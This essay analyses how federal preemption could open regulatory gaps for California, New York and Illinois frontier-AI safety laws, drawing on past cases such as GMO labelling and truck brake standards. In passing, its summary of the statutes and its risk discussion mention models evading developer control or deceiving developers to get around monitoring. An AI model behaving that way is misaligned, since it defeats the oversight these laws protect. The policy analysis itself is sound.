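# Avoiding regulatory gaps when AI oversight shifts between levels of government

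## State AI laws, federal preemption and the dates that matter

In the United States, the federal government and the states can regulate the same subject, so a company may have to obey two sets of rules. Congress can end this by passing a law that displaces the state rules, which is called preemption. It has done so in food labelling, chemicals, banking and other fields, and since 2025 the White House and some members of Congress have pressed for preemption in artificial intelligence.

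California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, meaning the largest general-purpose models and the companies that train them, but Congress has not. If a federal law displaces the state laws before its own duties take effect, or before any agency can enforce them, there will be a regulatory gap, a period when the companies have no enforceable duties under either. Whether a gap opens depends largely on dates, which are easy to misread.

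### How preemption works

Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the US Constitution, which makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land." When a valid federal statute conflicts with a state statute, judges must apply the federal one. Federal agency rules have the same force, as long as the agency stays within the power Congress gave it. A president can use an executive order to instruct federal agencies, but the order preempts state law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution or a statute gives the president.

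Preemption is express when the legislature writes it into the statute. States also expressly preempt their own cities' rules. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on frontier AI, displaces any rule that a city, county or local agency adopted on or after January 1, 2025, if the rule specifically concerns how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A city ordinance on AI in hiring survives, and so would a catastrophic-risk ordinance adopted in 2024. Drafters of a federal clause face the same choices about which subject to cover, whose rules to displace and what date to set. The outcome of preemption lawsuits often depends on what the subject covers.

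Preemption can also be implied, when Congress wrote no such clause but a court infers from the rest of the statute that it displaces state law. In field preemption, federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that judges conclude Congress left the states no room. In conflict preemption, either a company cannot obey both laws or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. For example, if a hypothetical federal statute ordered developers to keep certain safety incidents secret and a state ordered them to publish the same incidents, no company could comply with both, and the state duty would fall. Disputes over whether a state law obstructs Congress's goals are much less predictable, since two judges can read the purposes of one statute differently. Courts often start by presuming that Congress did not mean to displace state law in areas that states have long regulated, such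 as health and safety, although the Supreme Court has applied that presumption inconsistently.

A federal law can also leave states a role. A federal floor lets states demand more than the federal minimum, while a federal ceiling does not. For example, California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. If Congress enacted a 15-day deadline, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor but would have to allow 15 days under a ceiling.

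SB 53 provides that it does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law," which would be true under the Supremacy Clause anyway. The act is also severable, meaning that the rest stands if one part is held invalid, so a federal law that preempted only the incident-reporting requirements would leave the act's other requirements in place.

### Enactment, effect, compliance, enforcement

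Commentators often confuse four dates when they discuss when a law starts. Enactment is the day the bill becomes law, normally when a governor or president signs it. The effective date is the day the law, or one clause of it, gains legal force. The compliance date is the day from which a company must perform a particular duty and can be penalised for failing. First enforcement is the day an official first uses the power to penalise, a date that statutes do not specify.

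In Illinois, the duty to publish a safety framework begins a year after the law that creates it takes effect. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but developers don't have to comply with the framework requirement until January 1, 2028. The state's Attorney General therefore cannot sue a developer over a missing or ignored framework before 2028, and may never do so.

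New York delayed the effective date of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act after enacting it. The act was enacted on December 19, 2025, according to *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The original text was to take effect on the ninetieth day after that. Governor Kathy Hochul had agreed on changes with the legislature before signing the act, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the ninety-day clause with an effective date of January 1, 2027.

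Ninety days from December 19, though, is March 19. By that count, the original act was in force for eight days before the amendment postponed it. The slip was probably harmless, because lawyers had been telling clients to expect January 1, 2027 ever since Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Still, the legislature seems to have accidentally put into force a law it was trying to postpone, even though it controlled both bills. In a handover between Congress and a state, two bodies would set the dates, which could make such a mistake more likely.

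### The three state laws side by side

The three laws have nearly identical definitions, duties and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers.

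The duties concern catastrophic risk, which all three statutes define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. The term "critical safety incident" covers theft or alteration of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model, but only if death or bodily injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it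 and materially raises catastrophic risk.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 2025; amendments March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California |
| Published safety framework (large developers) | From January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |
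| Transparency report with each new model | From January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | No date of its own; January 1, 2027 on a plain reading |
| Critical safety incident report | Within 15 days, from January 1, 2026 | Within 72 hours, from January 1, 2027 | Within 72 hours, from January 1, 2027 |
| Disclosure statement (large developers) | None | Every two years, from January 1, 2027 | Every year, from January 1, 2027 |
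| Independent audit (large developers) | None | None | Every year, from January 1, 2028 |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the Attorney General |
| Who sues | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

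SB 53 contains no effective date, so it took effect on January 1, 2026, under the default rule for ordinary statutes in California's constitution. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) gave that date when the governor signed the law.

Each company writes its own framework, which explains how it sets danger thresholds, tests models against them, protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents and manages the risks of using its own models internally. A large developer that breaks its published framework is liable for the civil penalty. John Bailey, who compares the three laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), thinks mandated transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. If a federal law displaced these statutes, the frameworks could stay on the companies' websites unchanged, but Attorneys General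 could no longer fine a company under the statutes for ignoring its framework.

Frontier developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model, with basic facts such as its release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. In all three states, large developers must also send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state every three months, unless they settle on another reasonable schedule.

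The incident deadlines differ in both length and starting point. California's 15 days run from the day the developer discovers the incident. The 72 hours in New York and Illinois start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, which may be earlier. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

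Only Illinois requires an audit. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the results. Auditors get access to unredacted material. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, but the act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports could appear well after the audit requirement begins in January 2028.

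Lawyers disagree about whether the Illinois transparency reports are required from 2027 or 2028. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says most provisions start in 2027, with the framework and audit requirements coming later. American Legal Blogger puts the transparency reports in 2028. The statute seems to support 2027, because the framework and audit clauses each give a 2028 date and the transparency clause gives none. The argument for 2028 is that large developers must summarise assessments made under their framework, and Illinois does not require a framework until then. But these companies should already have one, because California requires it.

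The penalties are small for the companies that would pay them, since $1 million is only 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold. New York's original act allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the amendment cut both by 90 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In all three states, only large frontier developers face these penalties. A smaller company that trains a frontier-scale model must still publish the basic transparency report and report incidents, but the Attorney General cannot seek a civil penalty under these provisions if it fails to. New York and Illinois also let the agency that receives the reports fine a developer $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement, and charge large developers for the cost of running the law.

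California and Illinois bar frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report serious dangers or violations, but New York's amended act has no such protection. New York's new office has a general power to write rules, including further reporting requirements, so the duties there may grow without new legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

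All three laws allow a federal standard to replace at least some of their own requirements. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The state then treats a developer as compliant if it declares that it will follow the federal standard. A developer that fails to meet that standard violates California law and can still face state penalties. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies. New York has the same arrangement but also requires developers to send the state copies of their federal reports when they file them. In Illinois, a developer can satisfy the whole act this way, but only if the federal standard includes independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

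These clauses provide for a handover without a gap, as long as the state law remains in force. KPMG (2026) considers it unclear whether the option to follow federal standards would reduce the risk of preemption. The option probably would not help if Congress displaced the state acts outright, because the designation power would end with them.

### The federal position in December 2026

In mid-2025 the budget bill moving through Congress contained a moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal safety duties to replace them. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas worked on a compromise that would have allowed state laws on children and online privacy, but it failed, and in July the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium, according to DC Journal. That autumn House Republicans considered attaching a moratorium to the annual defence bill, then dropped the idea.

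State legislators saw the July vote as leaving them room to proceed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that California senator Scott Wiener proposed new transparency requirements for his bill, SB 53, that month, that New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act, and that a Michigan Republican also introduced a frontier AI bill.

President Trump then issued Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard," and the Attorney General to set up a litigation task force to bring the cases. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. The order does not itself invalidate any state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution, for instance by burdening commerce between states, or conflicts with an existing federal law, and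 no federal frontier AI statute exists for SB 53 to conflict with. If a court struck down California's incident-reporting duty, no federal duty would replace it.

In March 2026 the White House published a national policy framework for AI, which is a proposal to Congress and does not bind companies. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* describes the administration's argument that fifty regulatory regimes would make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. A June 2026 executive order on model reviews also imposes no duty on developers, because the reviews are voluntary.

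*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the argument about a patchwork of state laws and concludes that a federal framework has to be a single preemptive statute. The argument has merit for AI law in general, since legislators in 42 states introduced 210 bills in 2025 that could affect private AI companies. It is much weaker for the frontier laws. Most start-ups fall below the thresholds, and a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours of reasonable suspicion meets the deadline in all three states, though it must file in each. OpenAI has endorsed the shared template as the basis of a national standard, according to MultiState. The Illinois audit is the only large duty that a company would not already owe elsewhere.

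No binding federal statute on frontier AI exists as of early December 2026. Several proposals are in circulation, including a House draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In mid-November, Londono still described AI legislation as something for the incoming Congress to pass, and expected the president to veto anything heavy-handed (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026). That Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse and must be reintroduced.

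New York's law and most of the Illinois law take effect two days before that. Unless the outgoing Congress acts in its last weeks, any federal preemption clause will affect three state laws already in force and an Illinois audit requirement that no company has yet had to meet.

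## What counts as a regulatory gap

If Congress displaced the California, New York and Illinois laws, their duties might not all lapse and return together. A federal statute could take over incident reporting from its first day, leave safety frameworks to a rule that an agency had yet to write, and omit the Illinois audit altogether. One figure for the whole handover would hide these differences, so it is better to work out the gap for each duty:

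gap = date the federal duty becomes enforceable − date the state duty stops being enforceable

A regulatory gap is the time between the end of one government's rule and the date its replacement becomes enforceable. If a state reporting duty ends on March 1 and the federal one becomes enforceable on September 1, the gap is 184 days. If the state duty runs until December 1 instead, the two duties overlap, and companies owe both reports for 91 days.

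A duty counts as enforceable if someone can take a formal step against a company that neglects it. Even publishing an unfavorable audit of the company would qualify. A federal duty can therefore leave no period without an enforceable duty and still be much weaker than the state duty it replaces.

A coverage gap arises when federal law preempts state rules without replacing all of them. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) finds this flaw in the House draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years. A capacity gap arises when a legal duty exists but nobody can enforce it. For example, the Federal Election Commission needs four commissioners to open an investigation, and it had fewer for most of the period between September 2019 and December 2020, even though campaign finance law stayed in force.

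In a permanent vacuum, the state duty ends and no federal duty ever replaces it, so the formula has no second date. A coverage gap becomes a permanent vacuum if Congress never fills it and the states remain barred from doing so.

Alvarez (2025) points out in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that a moratorium only pauses state authority, so the gap closes when the state law takes effect again. Under the versions of the AI moratorium that Congress considered in 2025, that would have taken five or ten years.

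### Labels on genetically modified food

The longest gap in time among the cases here was in food labeling. In May 2014, Vermont passed Act 120, which required labels on genetically engineered food. The state's Attorney General adopted the detailed rule in April 2015, and the labels became mandatory on July 1, 2016, according to the *GE Food Labeling Rule* (2020) from the Vermont Attorney General's Office. For the first six months, the office would presume that an unlabeled product had reached the shop before July 1, so a manufacturer was liable only if evidence showed otherwise.

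Vermont's labeling law had been in force for 28 days when President Obama signed a federal replacement, the U.S. Congress' *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2016), on July 29, 2016. The federal law forbids states to "continue in effect" any requirement to label food or seed as genetically engineered, and it does not delay the start of that ban. The Senate Agriculture Committee's report on the legislation, *S. 2609, Related to Roberts Senate Amendment #4935 to S. 764* (2016), describes the preemption as immediate. Vermont's Attorney General announced on August 2 that the office would no longer enforce the state law.

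The federal act gave the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) two years to write the replacement, and the department took 145 days longer. The final rule, USDA's *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2018), came out on December 21, 2018, and took effect on February 19, 2019. Its implementation date was January 1, 2020, by which larger companies were to start identifying the foods that would need a label. Disclosure became mandatory on January 1, 2022.

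From July 29, 2016 to January 1, 2022 is 1,982 days, or about five years and five months. Counting only to the rule's effective date gives 935 days, less than half the gap. USDA's delay in finishing the rule accounts for only 145 of the 1,982 days. Congress had allowed 730 days for rulemaking, and the remaining 1,107 were a transition period that USDA granted after it had finished the rule.

That figure holds only for some foods. USDA decided that the federal definition covered only food with detectable modified genetic material, which left out many highly refined ingredients, such as corn oil and sugar. On October 31, 2025, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court held that USDA had misread the statute, according to Eichenberger, a research fellow writing for the National Agricultural Law Center. In August 2026 a district judge ruled that the exclusion will end on January 1, 2028, whether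 or not USDA has a new rule ready (Begley and Schultz 2026, *Court Sets January 1, 2028 Deadline to Address Key USDA Bioengineered Rule*). The order could extend the labelling requirement to chips, sodas and other ultraprocessed products, according to Zimmerman (2026, *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling*).

Two other groups of products have no federal date. USDA's rule exempts manufacturers with less than $2.5 million in annual receipts, but states still cannot require them to label. VTDigger's *Obama signs into law new federal food labeling requirements* (2016) reported that the federal act also displaced a 2004 Vermont law on labelling genetically engineered seed. The federal standard applies only to food for people, so it does not cover seed.

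| What Vermont required companies to label | State duty ended | Federal duty enforceable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food with detectable modified genetic material | July 29, 2016 | January 1, 2022 | Gap of 1,982 days |
| Highly refined ingredients | July 29, 2016 | January 1, 2028, under the court's order | Gap of 4,173 days |
| Food from very small manufacturers | July 29, 2016 | None | Permanent vacuum |
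| Seed | July 29, 2016 | None | Permanent vacuum |

Congress allowed states to require disclosure if their requirements are identical to USDA's. But states had no requirements to copy until USDA finished its rule, so they could not use this option for the first 875 days.

The federal duty is also weaker than Vermont's. Act 120 allowed penalties of up to $1,000 a day for each product. USDA can audit a company's records, hold a hearing and publish a summary of the results, but it cannot fine the company or recall the food. If a duty is enforceable only when violating it can lead to a fine, the gap is still open.

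### Spam and employer health plans

Congress handled commercial email differently in the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003. That September, California had passed a law that banned most unsolicited commercial email unless the recipient had agreed to receive it, and let recipients sue for $1,000 per message. The law was due to take effect on January 1, 2004, but President Bush signed CAN-SPAM on December 16, 2003, and its preemption clause and most of its duties also took effect on January 1.

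The gap in time was therefore zero days. This was possible because the main duties in CAN-SPAM are self-executing, meaning that they bind without an agency first writing a rule. Senders must not use false headers, must offer a working way to opt out, and must stop within ten business days of a request.

Californians still lost a good deal of protection. Their own law required companies to get permission before sending a first message, whereas CAN-SPAM lets them keep sending until the recipient objects. Ordinary recipients also lost the right to sue, which the federal act gives only to the Federal Trade Commission and certain other agencies, state officials and internet providers. Federal opt-out rules replaced the state ones immediately, but Congress never replaced the consent rule. The states kept their laws against false or deceptive email, and Bullock notes that the preemption clause covers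 only state laws that expressly regulate commercial email.

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) left a vacuum that has lasted for decades. Congress wrote it mainly to protect pensions, for which it set detailed federal duties. But the act also displaces state laws that "relate to" other employee benefit plans, including health plans, and it originally set almost no requirements for what a health plan must cover. States can still regulate insurance companies, so a policy that an employer buys must include the benefits the state requires. Those requirements don't apply to an employer that pays its workers' medical claims itself, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *FMC Corp. v. Holliday* (1990).

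Congress has since filled parts of the vacuum, with rules on maternity stays and mental health in 1996 and broader ones in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, but patients' remedies remain limited. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), two patients sued under a Texas law, saying that their health plans' refusal to cover treatment had injured them. The Court held that ERISA displaced their claims. Under ERISA, a patient can recover the benefit the plan should have paid, but generally not compensation for the injury. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who agreed with the result, quoted a lower-court judge's description of the situation as a "regulatory vacuum" and urged Congress to act.

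Nobody seems to have planned this outcome for health plans. The preemption clause covered all employee benefits, but the federal duties mostly covered pensions, and it took many years of court cases to show how much state regulation the clause had displaced without a federal replacement.

### How often Congress preempts without a replacement

*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) surveys past technologies from aviation to nuclear power. It finds that when Congress preempts state law, it usually puts a federal rule in its place, and that it rarely preempts an entire policy area. According to the paper, working out the federal rule often helps legislators decide which state powers to remove.

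Some of their cases support this well. Congress authorized the executive branch to write vehicle emissions rules in 1965 and did not agree to override state rules until 1967. For nutrition labels, it combined preemption with tough federal rules that the states could enforce but not change.

The finding holds for the food, email and employee benefits statutes, since all three contain federal duties and would count as replacements. It is less reassuring for individual duties, which a count of statutes misses. The federal food label arrived more than five years late for most products and never for seed. CAN-SPAM has no consent rule, and ERISA had hardly any rules on health coverage.

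A lack of rules is clearly not a gap when lawmakers intend it. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe how Congress reduced federal regulation of airlines in 1978 and barred states from making rules on "rates, routes, or services." Congress wanted airlines to compete, so it deliberately left the old rules unreplaced. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which Alvarez praises for its narrow scope and expiry date, stopped states from taxing internet access without creating a federal tax in its place. Congress kept extending the act and made it permanent in 2016.

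Food labelling was nearly another exception. Daloz (2015), testifying for Vermont, objected that a House draft would end all state labelling efforts "without offering a substantive federal requirement in its place." In March 2016 the Senate Agriculture Committee voted 14–6 for a bill whose official title described a voluntary standard. The mandatory duty came later, as a compromise.

Fu and Phillips-Robins add that Congress cannot simply forbid states to legislate, because the Supreme Court requires a preemptive law to be part of a federal scheme that regulates private actors. I doubt this requirement prevents gaps. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court explained that the airline law was valid because it gave airlines a federal right to operate free of certain state rules. Congress could presumably give AI developers a similar right.

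### Whether a short gap matters for frontier AI

A few months without state or federal duties might seem a minor cost of moving to a national standard. The argument that it is a serious cost has three premises:

1. State duties change what developers do.
2. Serious harm could happen during the gap.
3. Federal duties that begin later cannot undo that harm.

Vermont's GMO labeling law supports the first premise, since it affected companies across the country although it was in force for four weeks. *Vermont Driving Push for Federal GMO Labeling Law*, from Iowa State's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation, reports that some manufacturers changed their labels nationwide before the law took effect, while others restricted what they sold in the state. Some companies paused shipments, according to *Vermont will not enforce food labeling law*, from the dairy trade association IDFA.

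One objection is that frontier developers would behave much the same without the state laws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published safety frameworks before any state required one. The state laws also require little. Bullock points out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare framework in general terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. Vermont Business Magazine's *Vermont Attorney General Sorrell will not enforce GMO food labeling law* reported a similar hope for voluntary action. Once the state stopped enforcing the law, Sorrell hoped companies would keep their labels "because it is the right thing to do."

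I think this objection is right about the published frameworks, since most companies would probably leave them online. It is much weaker for incident reports. A company that has lost control of a model, or had its weights stolen, has strong reasons to keep quiet, and nobody outside would know what it had left out. A company's promise also cannot fully replace the whistleblower protections in California and Illinois, since the company is the party that might retaliate.

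The second premise depends on how fast the risks are changing. One rough indicator is ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1 percent (*ARC-AGI-3*). In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026). A gap as long as the one for food labels would last about eight times as long as the period between those results. The test does not measure danger, but it suggests that regulators could face very different models after even a one-year gap.

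Other laws would still apply during a gap. Someone injured by a model could sue its developer, as long as the federal law did not preempt those claims. The federal government can also act quickly without a frontier statute. The best evidence is from June 12, 2026, when it used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public.

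These powers work best when someone already knows about the problem. A lawsuit usually follows the injury, and export controls do not require a developer to report that a model has evaded its monitoring. Bullock describes the Fable decision as a scramble in which officials used possibly questionable legal authority and gave the company no due process. Losing the state reports would probably mean officials are caught by surprise more often.

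The third premise is the easiest to accept. Shoppers who could not identify genetically modified corn in 2017 could do so in 2022. The delay deprived them of information but did not harm their health, since the expert consensus was that the food was as safe as any other. But a later rule could not retrieve stolen model weights, which can be copied indefinitely, or reverse the deaths described in state definitions of catastrophic risk.

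An irreversible harm can be too unlikely to justify much effort to prevent it. The expected cost of a gap is roughly its length, times the extra yearly probability of catastrophe without the duty, times the size of the harm. Suppose that losing incident reports adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability, an invented figure, since nobody has a good estimate of the real one. Over six months that is 0.05 points. For a $1 billion catastrophe, the states' threshold for property damage, the expected cost is $500,000, which is less than the maximum penalty for one violation. For a catastrophe that kills a million people, at about $13 million per life, it is $6.5 billion. People who dismiss short gaps and people who fear them may mostly disagree about how likely the very large catastrophes are.

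A gap of a few months might well be acceptable if it were necessary to get uniform federal regulation. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for federal regulation is strongest for model development, because it is a national industry with large economies of scale and needs expertise that states would struggle to hire. Bullock argues that a federal agency could make audits work in a way that Illinois cannot.

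It is less clear why uniform rules should require a gap. A single federal standard makes the rules uniform from the day its duties begin, and ending state law earlier only spares companies the state duties in the meantime. That saved food manufacturers money, because they would otherwise have redesigned packages for Vermont and then again for USDA. Frontier developers, by contrast, have been complying with California's law since January 2026, and most of what New York and Illinois add is similar. If the state duties are as light as critics say, keeping them for another year would cost the companies very little.

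## What event ends the force of state law

After Congress acts, state duties last until the trigger, the event that ends the force of the state law. Congress can choose as the trigger the day the federal law passes, a fixed later date, the day a federal standard takes effect, or an agency finding, for example that federal rules are adequate.

Vermont's labeling requirement for genetically modified food shows how much the choice of event matters. Congress ended the state duty when it enacted the federal labeling law, 1,982 days before companies had to comply with the federal rule. If Congress had ended the state duty two years later, on USDA's deadline for issuing the rule, the gap would have been 1,252 days. If it had waited until the rule took effect, the gap would have been 1,047 days. Keeping the state duty until the federal compliance date would have left no gap.

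| Trigger | Who controls the date | Can companies know it in advance? | If the agency does nothing | Gap for Vermont's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enactment | Congress and the president | Not before the president signs | State law has already ended | 1,982 days |
| Fixed later date | Congress | Yes, from enactment | State law ends on schedule | 1,252 days, with a two-year date |
| Federal standard taking effect | The agency, subject to the courts | Once the agency publishes its final rule | State law continues | 1,047 days |
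| Agency finding | The agency | Usually not | State law continues, unless Congress wrote a default | Depends on what the agency must find |

Congress used all four triggers in the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, which made nutrition information mandatory on most packaged food. Manufacturers wanted uniform national rules in return, so the act also displaced many state labelling requirements. Congress grouped those requirements by subject and chose a trigger for each group.

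### Enactment

Some state standards of identity ended when the president signed the 1990 act on November 8. These standards define what a product must contain to use a name such as "peanut butter." This opened no gap, because the act displaced state standards only for foods that already had a federal one.

The states temporarily lost some enforcement power. The act let them sue in their own names over violations of the federal labelling rules, but only from November 8, 1992. For the two years before that, only federal officials could enforce the federal standard. A state whose standard differed from the federal one could enforce neither, though the act allowed it to adopt and enforce an identical rule of its own.

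An enactment trigger is much riskier when there are no federal rules yet. The AI moratorium that the Senate struck in July 2025 is a clear example. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) quotes the original text, under which no state could enforce a law regulating AI for "the 10-year period beginning on the date of the enactment." Because the moratorium banned enforcement, it would apparently have stopped a state from suing even over a violation that happened before the ban began.

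When a federal statute ends state law on enactment, companies cannot know the date until the president signs. Vermont's food manufacturers had to prepare for a labeling requirement that Congress displaced 28 days after it took effect. Agency delay then did them no harm, because the state duty had ended and the federal one had not begun. The companies that lobby hardest for preemption therefore have little reason to press for the federal rule once state law is preempted.

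### A fixed later date

The 1990 act left state rules on imitation foods, net weight, ingredient lists and the manufacturer's name and address in force until November 8, 1991, a year after enactment. The Institute of Medicine's *Food Labeling* (1992), a study the act required, sets out the schedule but lists state rules on imitation foods among those that ended at enactment. Federal ingredient rules also changed in 1991. For example, the act required drinks containing fruit juice to declare the percentage of juice from the same date that the state ingredient rules ended.

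A fixed date is the easiest trigger to plan around. Companies know how long they must obey the state law, and states can use the time to rewrite their rules to match the federal ones. But the state law ends on that date even if the federal rules aren't ready. Suppose the president signed a frontier AI law on March 1, 2027, which ended the state laws a year later and told an agency to write an incident-reporting rule in the meantime. If that rule became enforceable only on September 1, 2029, the gap would last 549 days.

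Congress could pass another law to postpone the date, but it would have to notice the problem in time and overcome opposition from companies about to be freed from the state duties. A fixed date is much safer when the federal duties are self-executing, as CAN-SPAM's main duties were.

### A federal standard taking effect

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 made preemption depend on whether a federal standard existed. The current version, in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, applies "when a motor vehicle safety standard is in effect." A state may then keep its own standard for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance only if the two are identical. A federal standard on headlamps therefore does not affect a state standard on brakes, and if the federal agency never writes a brake standard, the state's remains in force.

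In *Freightliner Corp. v. Myrick* (1995), the Supreme Court had to decide what effect a federal standard has when it is still published but no longer in force. Federal regulators had adopted Standard 121 in 1971, which set stopping distances for trucks and required them to stay in their lane while braking. Manufacturers could not meet it without antilock brakes, which some considered unreliable and dangerous. Several sued the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and in 1978 the Ninth Circuit suspended the requirements until the agency had better evidence. NHTSA stopped applying them to trucks and trailers but left the text in the Code of Federal Regulations so it could easily reinstate them.

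Two tractor-trailers without antilock brakes later jackknifed into oncoming traffic in Georgia. One crash left Ben Myrick paralysed and brain-damaged, and the other killed Grace Lindsey. The plaintiffs argued under state law that designing a truck without antilock brakes was negligent. The manufacturers replied that federal law still displaced the claims, because the absence of a federal standard was itself a form of regulation.

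The Court rejected this argument without dissent. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that there was "simply no minimum, objective standard stated at all," so the states were free to set their own. The result could have been different if NHTSA had decided that trucks should be free of all such rules. In *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield* (1978), a case about oil tankers, the Court had said a federal choice not to regulate can bind the states when Congress has given the federal government all authority over a subject. But truck brakes had no federal standard only because NHTSA had lost in court.

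This wording would protect the state AI laws well. If a federal law displaced SB 53's incident-reporting duty only while a federal reporting standard was in effect, and a court then suspended that standard, California could enforce its own duty again unless the legislature had repealed it. Truck safety depended more on lawsuits like Myrick's, which can compensate people after a crash but do not specify in advance which brakes manufacturers must fit.

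NHTSA had already adopted a new requirement more than five weeks before the Court ruled. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (1995), published on March 10, 1995, required antilock brakes on new truck tractors from March 1, 1997, about 19 years after the Ninth Circuit's decision. The Court's opinion does not mention the new rule and states that NHTSA had taken no final action to reinstate its stopping-distance standard. The new rule made no difference to the result because it was not yet in effect.

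The new rule also shows that "in effect" can be ambiguous. The changes to Standard 121 became effective on March 1, 1997, but makers of air-braked trailers and single-unit trucks did not have to comply until March 1, 1998. If a state had its own antilock rule for trailers, it is unclear which date would have ended it. Ending it in 1997 would have left a year in which no government could require antilock brakes on a new trailer. A court might well have avoided this by holding that no standard was in effect for trailers until their makers had to comply. Congress could remove the doubt by specifying that state law loses its force on the compliance date.

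#### Workplaces and medical devices

Section 18(a) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which appears in OSHA's *State Jurisdiction and State Plans*, lets states regulate any workplace safety issue "with respect to which no standard is in effect." Once a federal standard takes effect, a state that wants its own rules on that issue needs federal approval for a plan to develop and enforce them.

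*Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Ass'n* (1992), a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter, describes how strictly the Supreme Court applied this rule. Illinois required 40 hours of training for hazardous waste equipment operators and 4,000 hours of experience for crane operators, and argued that its law protected the public as well as workers. The Court held that federal law displaced the Illinois rules anyway, because a federal standard covered the same issue and the state had no approved plan.

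The wording of the trigger in the federal regulation *29 CFR 1902* differs slightly from the statute's. Under the regulation, the state loses its authority when a federal standard "has been issued." A standard can be issued months before it takes effect, and employers would have neither a state nor a federal duty in between. The statute should prevail if the two conflict, but an employer could cite the regulation to argue that the state rule had already ended.

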